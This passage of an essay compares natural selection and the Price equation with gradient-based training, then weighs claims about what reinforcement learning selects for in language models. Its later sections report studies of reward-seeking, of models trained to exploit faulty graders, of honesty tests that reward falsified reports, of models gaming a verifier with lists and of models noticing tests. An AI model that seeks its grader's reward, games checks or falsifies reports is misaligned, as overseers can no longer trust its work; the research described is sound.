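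A common way to learn from rewards is to make the choices in a rewarded attempt more likely. When p is 50 per cent, this can't help, because every rewarded attempt contains one A, which pushes p up, and one B, which pushes it down by the same amount.

Selection and training reach an allele frequency of 50 per cent at very different speeds. If both homozygotes die, all the survivors are heterozygotes, so an allele at 10 per cent reaches 50 per cent in one generation. A training program usually adjusts a parameter θ, which can take any value, and sets the allele's frequency to p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), which keeps p between 0 and 1. The slope of mean fitness with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(2 − 4p), or 0.144 when p is 10 per cent. With a step size of 1, the first step raises p only to 11.4 per cent.

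The policy gets stuck because both slots share one probability. If each slot had its own, the gradient would still be zero with both at 50 per cent, but a small disturbance would restart training. At 51 and 49 per cent, the expected reward is 0.5002, and the gradient pushes the two probabilities further apart until one slot always holds A and the other always holds B. The genetic counterpart would be a duplication that put both alleles on the same chromosome, so that every organism could inherit both.

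Letting the policy's second choice depend on its first would also solve the problem. Language models produce text this way, in small pieces that can each depend on the earlier ones. The example therefore shows a limit of policies that can't coordinate their choices, not of gradient methods in general.

### What the gradient averages over

In ordinary training, the contexts in the average are training examples. Consider a network that has a single parameter, c, and answers every question with c. Half of the correct answers are 0 and half are 10, and the loss is the squared error. When c is 5, the slope of the loss is +10 for the first half of the examples and −10 for the second. The average is zero, so training stops, although every answer is wrong by 5. As with S at its equilibrium, two strong and opposite effects average to zero. A network with an input that distinguished the two kinds of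 question could answer them all correctly.

A parameter's gradient is calculated at the current values of the other parameters, not averaged over the values they could take. Suppose a network's output is the product of two parameters, a and b, and the correct output is 1. If both are 0.5, the slope of the squared error with respect to a is −0.75, so raising a slightly reduces the error. If a is 0.5 and b is −0.5, the slope is +1.25, and raising a increases the error. In a population of networks where a is 0.5 and b is split equally between these two values, the average slope would be +0.25, so lowering a slightly would reduce the average error. But training the first network uses only that network's value of b, so gradient descent raises a.

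So the partner allele has no close counterpart in ordinary training. The fitness of S is an average over copies with different partners, but a parameter has only one set of partners at a time. Those partners change during training, so the program has to recalculate the gradient after every step, just as a biologist has to recalculate the fitness of S every generation.

Calculating each parameter's effect separately works only when the steps are small. With a and b both at 0.5, the loss is 0.5625. A step size of 0.1 raises each parameter to 0.575. Changing only one would lower the loss by 0.055, and changing both lowers it by 0.114, so the effects nearly add up. A step size of 1 would raise each parameter to 1.25. Changing only one would then lower the loss by 0.42, but changing both would lower it by only 0.25, because the product overshoots. With small enough steps, the effects nearly add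 up for almost any smooth function, so near-additivity in a single training step is poor evidence that parameters work independently. A large additive variance is poor evidence that genes work independently for the same reason.

### Dropout and good mixers

Dropout, introduced by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 2012, comes closer to the genetic average. A network is made of units, each of which combines its inputs into one number. Dropout switches off a random selection of units, often half of them, each time the network is trained on an example. The same parameters therefore have to work in many sub-networks, and over many steps the gradient averages over these sub-networks as well as over examples.

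Suppose a network's output is the sum of two units and the correct output is 1. Without dropout, values of 3 and −2 give no error, because each unit makes up for the other. If dropout turns each unit off half the time, the pair's average squared error is 3.5. The best values are then two-thirds for each unit, which reduce the average to 0.33. Dropout thus penalises units that are useful only with a particular partner.

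When Nitish Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues described the method more fully in 2014, they compared it to sexual reproduction. Sex breaks up successful combinations of genes, so a gene has to do well with whatever other genes it gets. They took this idea from a theory by the biologist Adi Livnat and colleagues, who call an allele's ability to do well in many genetic combinations its mixability.

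The comparison is imperfect because dropout removes a unit's partners at random but doesn't replace them with different versions. The units that remain still have their current parameters, so dropout is more like disabling genes than reshuffling alleles.

Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2012), in *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution*, connected mixability to an existing learning method. They treated genes as players in a game, the alleles of each gene as its possible moves, and the fitness of the resulting organism as a payoff that all the players share. When differences in fitness are small, an allele's frequency changes according to

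new frequency = old frequency × (1 + s × the allele's average payoff) / (1 + s × the overall average payoff),

where s is the strength of selection. Computer scientists call this rule multiplicative weights. A learner who uses it keeps a weight for each option and raises the weights of those that have done better. Chastain and colleagues developed the argument further in *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (2014).

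Their model also shows how sex affects which combination wins. Suppose each organism has one copy of each of two genes, with these fitnesses:

| | Y1 | Y2 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| X2 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

X1 and Y1 each start at 20 per cent and occur independently. X1 is usually paired with Y2, so its average fitness is only 0.982, compared with 1.010 for X2. Y1 and Y2 have the same averages as X1 and X2 respectively. Both X1 and Y1 die out, and the population reaches a fitness of 1.02. Without sex, the 4 per cent of organisms with both X1 and Y1 would pass on the pair intact, and their descendants would eventually take over with a fitness of 1.03. Chastain and colleagues note in a footnote that selection without sex finds the largest number in such a table, while selection with sex finds the rows and columns with the highest averages.

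Mixability is defined as average fitness, the quantity that critics of genic selection call bookkeeping. But an allele with a high average doesn't necessarily do well with every partner. If two partners are equally common, an allele with a fitness of 1.03 with one and 0.99 with the other has the same average as an allele with a fitness of 1.01 with both. Although only the first allele's fitness depends on its partner, selection favors the two equally until the partners' frequencies change.

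Meir and Parkes (2015) later corrected parts of the argument in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*. They showed that, contrary to the model's assumption, alleles of different genes don't stay independent. In one example the alleles start out independent, but after one generation a combination that would make up 8.8 per cent of the population under independence makes up 9.4 per cent. They proved that a version of the correspondence holds without assuming independence or weak selection. But they rejected the claim that sexual populations maximise some special quantity, because the property in question follows from the population settling down, wherever it settles.

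*Game changing mutation* (Edhan and Hellman, 2025) models organisms with one copy of each gene. In this model, the slope of mean fitness against an allele's frequency, with the other frequencies held fixed, equals the allele's average fitness. This again requires independent alleles. Wright's version contains a factor of a half because each organism draws two alleles from the same pool. Edhan and Hellman also prove that a sexual population climbs to a local peak, which needn't be the highest, as X2 and Y2 illustrate.

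### Selection and gradient descent in one equation

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank has proposed a more general link. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, starts with a population of parameter settings that differ in performance. If the values themselves don't change, the Price equation leaves only the covariance between a parameter and fitness, which is the parameter's variance multiplied by the slope of the line that best fits fitness against the parameter. Frank extends this to many parameters and adds two terms:

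change = M × f + b + ξ.

The force f is the slope of performance against each parameter, and the metric M rescales it. In a population, M contains the variances and covariances of the parameters. The bias b covers anything else that moves the parameters in a consistent direction, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise.

As the members of the population become more similar, the slope of the best-fitting line approaches the gradient. For example, suppose performance is the cube of a single parameter. If half the population has a value of 0 and half has 2, the slope is 4. If the values are 0.9 and 1.1 instead, the slope is 3.01, close to the gradient of 3 at their mean of 1.

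Frank orders learning methods by where they get their information. The range runs from methods that use derivatives at a single setting of the parameters to populations and the evolution strategies that imitate them, which test many slightly different settings and combine the results. Evolution strategies vary all the parameters at once, so they average each parameter's effect over different values of the others. In this respect they resemble selection more closely than ordinary training does.

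Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training large networks, uses a small random batch of examples at each step. Frank calls it a "quasi-population method", partly because sampling noise makes the parameters wander over a range of settings. But the batch at any one step is a population of examples rather than networks.

Frank describes his law as a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. The law therefore can't show that training is a kind of natural selection, any more than writing down an allele's mean fitness can show that selection acts on the allele. Grimmer (2026) makes a related complaint in *Direct From Darwin*, calling the law "taxonomic rather than generative". It sorts the parts of a learning method under evolutionary headings but doesn't identify an evolutionary process that would produce the method.

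Grimmer, a philosopher at Yale, starts from such a process. He imagines a large population whose members reproduce without sex, pass on a list of numbers as their genotype, and mutate at random. He then follows one lineage. As long as its members stay similar enough, their average genotype changes according to

new average = old average + V × the gradient of log fitness + drift,

where V is the lineage's variance. V acts as the step size. If the lineage starts with one individual, V is zero and selection has nothing to work on. Each generation of mutation then adds the same amount of variance, so the steps get longer. To stop V from growing, Grimmer follows only a random part of the lineage each generation. This adds drift, and he proves how large the drift must be for the simulation to remain faithful to the whole population. For V to stay constant, the variance of the drift must equal the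 variance that mutation adds.

With this kind of noise, stochastic gradient descent and several methods that also adjust for the curvature of the loss exactly or approximately simulate the imagined population. Adam, one of the most widely used training methods, fits only after Grimmer changes how it handles momentum.

This result is stronger than Frank's, but it gives little support to comparing a parameter with an allele. Without sex, the whole genome is inherited as what Grimmer calls "a single, indivisible allele". Selection then acts on complete lists of numbers, because nothing reshuffles a number into new combinations. Such reshuffling makes the fitness of a sickle allele an average over genotypes, so Grimmer's population lacks the feature that started the dispute about genes. The result instead makes training look like selection between whole genotypes.

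### One network is not a population

If we apply the Price equation literally to a single network, we get the awkward result that training involves no selection. With only one network, nothing varies, so the covariance between parameter and fitness is zero. All the change falls under the other term, which records differences between parents and offspring.

Frank answers that an update depends only on the slope and the scaling, so it doesn't matter whether these come from a population or from calculus. He is right about the arithmetic, but in a population, M describes existing variation, and a trait that doesn't vary can't respond to selection. For a single network, an engineer chooses M, and a parameter can move even though no network with a different value has ever existed. The alternative values of a parameter are only possible changes, whereas A and S are both present in the population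 and compete for places in the next generation.

The difference sometimes favours the gradient. The gradient measures how the loss changes when one parameter alone changes, so a parameter can't gain from its neighbours as the hitchhiking allele N gained from B. If changing the parameter has no effect on the loss, its gradient is zero. In this respect the gradient is more like Fisher's average effect than like a comparison of carriers with non-carriers.

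Parameters that don't affect the loss can still change. Engineers often add a rule that pulls every parameter towards zero, which Frank counts as part of the bias. This rule shrinks those parameters too, but that isn't evidence that smaller values improved performance.

The uniform-effect test is harder to satisfy. Changing a parameter often reduces the loss on some examples and increases it on others, as it did for the network that gave the same answer to every question. If raising a parameter reduces the loss by 0.3 per unit on nine examples and increases it by 1 on a tenth, the average slope is −0.17 and the program raises the parameter. Under Sober and Lewontin's test, we couldn't say that the higher value was favoured for its effect on the loss. But the program raised the parameter because of the average effect, so the test gives the wrong answer on this question.

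### Whether a gradient is bookkeeping

One test of whether a number is only bookkeeping is to imagine changing it. If a biologist wrote down the wrong average fitness for S, no child's chance of surviving malaria would change. If an engineer changed the gradient a training program had just calculated, for example by setting one entry to zero, the parameter would move differently or not at all. The gradient is therefore one of the causes of the update. Engineers rely on this when they limit the size of unusually large gradients to keep training stable.

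In the earlier billiard-ball analogy, the average fitness of S was like the average movement of many balls. A gradient averaged over a batch is more like the net force on a single ball, because all the examples in the batch push on the same parameter and their combined effect moves it. Training programs often add up these contributions without storing each one, so they may only ever hold the average in memory.

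The word "gradient" can also refer to a quantity that no program calculates. In the two-slot example, 2 − 4p is the slope of the expected reward over all possible attempts, but a learner would see only the attempts it made and would update p using an estimate from those. Frank writes such an estimate as the true gradient plus sampling noise. The true gradient describes where many such estimates would move the parameter on average, much as an allele's average fitness describes the combined result of many births and deaths. The true gradient can fairly be called a summary, but it still depends on causes, because it is an average of what changing the parameter would do.

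Even the gradient that drives an update explains only the change in the parameters. A zero gradient explains why a policy stays at 50 per cent, but not why half of its attempts fail. They fail because the policy fills the slots independently, which an engineer can discover only by looking at the failed attempts and seeing that the slots match. The same limit applies when people describe training by the behaviour it produces, because the gradient contains numbers only for parameters.

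## Judging claims about what training selects for

People often explain a model's behaviour by saying that training "optimizes" something or "selects for" a trait. Suppose a model apologises more often as training goes on. "Training selected for apologies" could mean that the apologies themselves earned reward, that apologetic answers earned reward for some other reason, or only that apologies became more common, which we already knew.

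### An equation that fits every change

The Price equation applies to all three cases, so it can't tell them apart. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers contain an apology before an update and 50 per cent do afterwards. Score an answer 1 if it has an apology and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be an answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. On average, ω is 1.25 for apologetic answers, 0.83 for the others and 1 overall. The covariance between ω and the score is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

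0.4 × 1.25 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.1.

This equals the rise from 40 to 50 per cent. But calculating ω requires the probabilities after the update, so the change that the equation seems to explain is one of its inputs. The equation would hold just as well if a faulty disk had caused the change by scrambling some of the parameters.

The theorist Matthijs van Veelen has made this criticism of the equation's use in biology since 2005. Putting data into an identity can't test a hypothesis, because the two sides are equal whatever the data are. A test needs a model that the data could contradict.

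### Traits that the reward doesn't mention

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply the equation to language models during reinforcement learning, which is training on rewards. They wanted to track traits that change even though the reward function doesn't target them. In the method they used, a model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

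The first experiment used an artificial policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Every action had a hidden quality, which alone determined its chance of a reward. Some actions also had a label. Labelled actions became more common when they tended to be of high quality and rarer when they tended to be of low quality.

The Price equation reproduced these changes exactly, as it had to. The evidence for hitchhiking comes from the design, in which the reward didn't depend on the label. Moving a label from one action to another would therefore not have changed either action's reward. There was selection for quality but only selection of the label, as with the neutral allele N.

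The second experiment trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, which was correct in a fixed share of cases. The model earned a reward for a correct answer, whether or not it agreed with the suggestion. After 100 updates, Soubki and colleagues tested whether changing a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer.

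| Share of training suggestions that were correct | Runs that ended up following nearly every wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The Price estimate of the change, averaged over the three runs, was within 0.016 of the measured value in every condition, which shows that the sampling was accurate. The table is much better evidence about causes than this agreement is, because the experimenters chose how reliable the suggestions were and used the same arithmetic problems in each condition.

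Following suggestions, though, was probably not a hitchhiker in the way that N was. With four options, a model that guesses is right 25 per cent of the time. If it copies suggestions that are 75 per cent reliable, it is right 75 per cent of the time, so copying earns reward by producing correct answers. In Sober's terms, there was selection for copying. The table fits this account, since copying took over only where it beat guessing.

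Soubki and colleagues count copying as a hitchhiker because their definition covers any trait that the reward function doesn't explicitly target and whose average covariance with ω across the updates isn't zero. For a trait that one can read from the text of an answer, these covariances add up to the trait's total change. Such a trait is therefore a hitchhiker whenever it is untargeted and its level has changed, even if random damage to the parameters caused the change.

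The paper's opening example has the same problem. Male long-tailed widowbirds have tail feathers about half a metre long, and Soubki and colleagues say the tail correlates with fitness but doesn't itself increase it. But in the 1982 experiment they cite, Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to some males' tails, and those males had more mating success. Unless the longer tails reduced the birds' number of offspring in some other way, that is evidence of selection for long tails. Their other example, the silver foxes that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959, is better. He chose animals only for tameness, and within a few generations some had floppy ears and spotted coats.

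### Internal features during mathematics training

Soubki and colleagues also tracked traits inside a model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, while it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. From 32,768 features they chose 15: the five most positively correlated with correct answers at the start of training, the five most negatively correlated, and five that were almost uncorrelated.

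Whether an answer contains an apology depends only on its text, but a training update can change how strongly an internal feature responds to the same text. For features, the Price equation therefore needs its second term, which accounts for changes in the score itself. Soubki and colleagues removed this term by measuring features at the network's twelfth layer and training only the layers after it.

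Over 20 updates in three runs, the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98, and the slope of the line relating them was 1.02. With unlimited samples both numbers would be exactly 1, so the close match gives no information about why the features changed.

The initial correlations are more informative because the researchers measured them before training. Features that correlated with correct answers generally became more active, while those that correlated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving. The initial correlations therefore roughly predicted the direction of change, but were poor predictors of how long it would last.

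Nobody altered a feature to see whether the model then got more problems right, so a feature that rose might have been part of the model's arithmetic or might only have accompanied it. Soubki and colleagues say their method is an "accounting mechanism" and does not forecast training. They suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer has an unwanted trait. If the trait then declined compared with a run without the penalty, that would at least show that the reward can control it.

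### Forecasts about varied training

Partway through a training run, a developer would rather know which traits will spread than have an exact account of those that already have. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims at this kind of prediction. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several training set-ups.

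If a decomposition adds up to the observed change, that shows only that its arithmetic is correct. The framework also makes a testable prediction that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and acts on that.

*Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) summarises a framework in which a model can act on several motivations. Success reinforces both the motivation and the skill used, and each carries over to similar tasks. Suppose there are two ways to do a task. Reward-seeking works 50 per cent of the time on every type of task. The ordinary method starts at 30 per cent on each type and improves by half a percentage point with each attempt at that type, but practice on one type doesn't help with another.

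At first the model seeks reward in 5 per cent of attempts. Each attempt raises the odds of reward-seeking by 2 per cent of the difference between the two methods' success rates, or lowers them if the ordinary method succeeds more often. The table shows the result after 1,000 attempts.

| Types of task | Attempts at each | Final success of the ordinary method | Final share of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
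| 10 | 100 | 80% | 2% |
| 100 | 10 | 35% | 64% |

With ten types, reward-seeking rises to about 10 per cent and then declines once the ordinary method overtakes it, but with a hundred types the ordinary method never catches up.

These numbers depend mostly on the assumption about how much practice at one task improves the ordinary method at others. If practice at any task improved it at all of them, reward-seeking would almost vanish in both cases. Some skills do carry over widely. Arithmetic, for instance, is useful in many tasks and has nothing to do with pleasing a grader. The forecast for a real model therefore depends on how far each skill carries over, which researchers have to measure separately. An experiment would also have to vary the diversity of the tasks while keeping their difficulty and the total computing the same.

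### Testing for reward-seeking by changing beliefs

A model that seeks reward and a model that does its job well can produce identical answers as long as the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar case from video games. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. While the coin stayed there, running right and seeking the coin predicted success equally well, so telling them apart required moving the coin.

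Højmark and colleagues did the equivalent by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders prefer one way of writing a piece of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

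grader gap = share of the first style when the grader prefers it − share of the first style when leadership prefers it.

If the first copy used a style in 90 per cent of its programs and the second in 20 per cent, the gap would be 70 percentage points. Comparing the grader with another authority matters because a model might use a style more often simply from having read a lot about it, no matter who preferred it.

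They applied the method to several stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early stages to the late ones. The gap stayed small when the documents set two other authorities, such as users and leadership, against each other. In honesty tests, a model could finish a task only by breaking a promise or falsifying a report. The late version's behaviour in these tests depended far more than the early version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task or being honest.

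Two further checks support the measure. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit faulty graders, and its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The researchers also trained three versions, one each to please users, graders and leadership. On short programming tasks, each had gaps in favour of the authority it had been trained to please. But even the original gpt-oss-120b had a sizeable gap without the extra training, so a single positive gap is hard to interpret without a comparison.

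The experiment shows by intervention that beliefs about the grader affect what the late model does, and that this effect was larger late in the run than early. It doesn't show that reward-seeking grew because it earned more reward than other strategies, since there was no second run with different rewards or less varied tasks. "Training made this model more reward-seeking" is well supported for that run, while "training selected for reward-seeking" is still a hypothesis about why that happened.

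A related trait in the open Olmo 3 models shows why it helps to know when in training a change happens. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* measures how often the models write that they are probably being tested. The rate was about 1 per cent during the initial training on text. It rose substantially when the models learned to imitate example answers, collapsed when they learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning. Two 32-billion-parameter versions had the same data at every stage, but one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning and roughly twice the rate, which is good evidence that the extra training caused the increase. However, the earlier rise came from imitation, so rewards can't explain the whole history of the trait, and a model can mention a test without seeking reward in it.

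### Circuits, motivations or whole policies

People who agree that training selects something may disagree about what. One candidate is the circuit, a group of connected parts in a network that perform some job together. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) writes in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that he used to think of circuits as units of selection that might even protect themselves from being trained away. He still finds the idea useful, but now thinks it skips the hard part of saying where one circuit ends and another begins. The Darwinian picture gives very different predictions depending on how one defines a circuit and its environment.

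One reason is that credit can be divided quite differently among the parts of two networks that behave identically. In the earlier network, whose output was a × b and should have been 1, values of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same output as values of 1 and 0.25. With the first pair, the slopes of the loss for a and b are both −0.75. With the second, they are −0.375 and −1.5. An allele doesn't have this problem, because a biologist can find its boundaries in the DNA without knowing its fitness.

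CarolusRenniusVitellius proposes looking for parts that are strengthened or weakened together and treating them as one circuit. This may well find useful groups. But if we define circuits this way, we can't then cite the fact that a circuit's parts were strengthened together as evidence that training selected the circuit.

Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, prefers to describe models by the computations that influence their actions, regardless of which parts carry them out. He takes the idea from an earlier account, the behavioral selection model, which defines a pattern's influence as the degree to which it is "counterfactually responsible" for an AI model's actions. A correlation with reward is therefore not enough to show that a pattern has influence, because the definition depends on how the model would act without it.

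Motivations are harder to identify than actions. Puria discusses inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that it may exploit a faulty grader. They hope training will then reinforce following instructions instead of seeking reward. Puria warns that it might reinforce reward-seeking anyway and teach the model to seek reward only in similar settings. The rewarded actions would be the same in both cases, so a record of which actions became more common can't show which motivation was reinforced.

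Selection can also act on whole agents. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives the examples of a training loop that carries only the rewarded instances of a model into the next round, and a customer who gives the next job to the instance that completed the last one. In both cases, the instance interacts as a whole with its environment and people keep or drop it for its own actions, much as breeders chose groups of hens. But if the instances have identical parameters and keep no memories, dropping some of them doesn't change the rest.

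Ordinary reinforcement learning produces different answers and scores them. In Hull's terms, answers are the nearest thing to interactors, while the parameters last from one update to the next. Training uses an answer's score to change the parameters rather than copying the answer. Those changes affect millions of other possible answers, which is why a habit rewarded in one kind of task can turn up in another.

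Replacing parts of a policy is a more direct way to find out what improved. Selvendran (2026) did this in *CO-GRAFT* with language models trained to search for information. The study divided the task into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and extracting the final answer. Either the trained model or its untrained predecessor could fill each role, which gives 16 combinations. Training had raised accuracy by up to 32 percentage points, but better queries never accounted for more than 15 per cent of the gain. In smaller base models, much of the gain depended on reasoning and deciding together.

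Selvendran divided the credit with Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over all the orders of adding the parts. Suppose accuracy is 20 per cent with neither of two roles trained, 22 per cent with either one trained, and 40 per cent with both. A role adds 2 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes second, so each gets a Shapley value of 10. That average hides the interaction, as an allele's average fitness does. Selvendran avoided this problem by reporting the interactions separately. In this example, the interaction is 40 − 22 − 22 + 20, or 16 points.

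### When the objective does explain

Some researchers think a training objective can explain a good deal without any account of units. The best-known case is *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023), which argues that a model trained to predict the next word of internet text should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even in tasks where that probability is irrelevant.

Decoding a simple cipher is such a task, because the rule for replacing letters is the same whatever the message. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, correctly decoded 51 per cent of messages that were probable sentences but only 13 per cent of improbable ones. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues tested o1, which OpenAI had also trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. It was much more accurate, but it still did better on probable text. The exact error rates are out of date, but the prediction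 could have failed, because a program that had simply learned the cipher would not have made this pattern of errors.

The explanation has to include the training data as well as the objective. A sentence's probability depends on what people have written, so the same objective would lead to different errors with different training text.

Rewards can explain specific errors too. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes models that had to find a logical rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". After training with a program that checked their answers, the models often listed each train's direction instead. The program checked only whether an answer gave the right direction for the trains it was shown, so a list earned as much as a rule. This explanation can be tested, because a checker that also used new trains would reject the lists.

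Equal rewards explain why the lists survived training, but not why models came to produce them more often. Explaining that also requires knowing which kind of answer the models could already produce and which was easier to improve. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* found something similar in two problems with known best solutions: scheduling activities and finding the longest rising sequence in a list of numbers. Rewards improved the models' scores, but often by strengthening superficial shortcuts.

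The arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues shows an even clearer gap between what the reward favoured and what training produced. Models trained without suggestions reached 99 per cent accuracy, whereas always copying suggestions that were 75 per cent reliable would earn a reward only 75 per cent of the time. Two of the three runs trained with such suggestions still ended up following nearly every wrong one, while the third, with the same reward function, did not.
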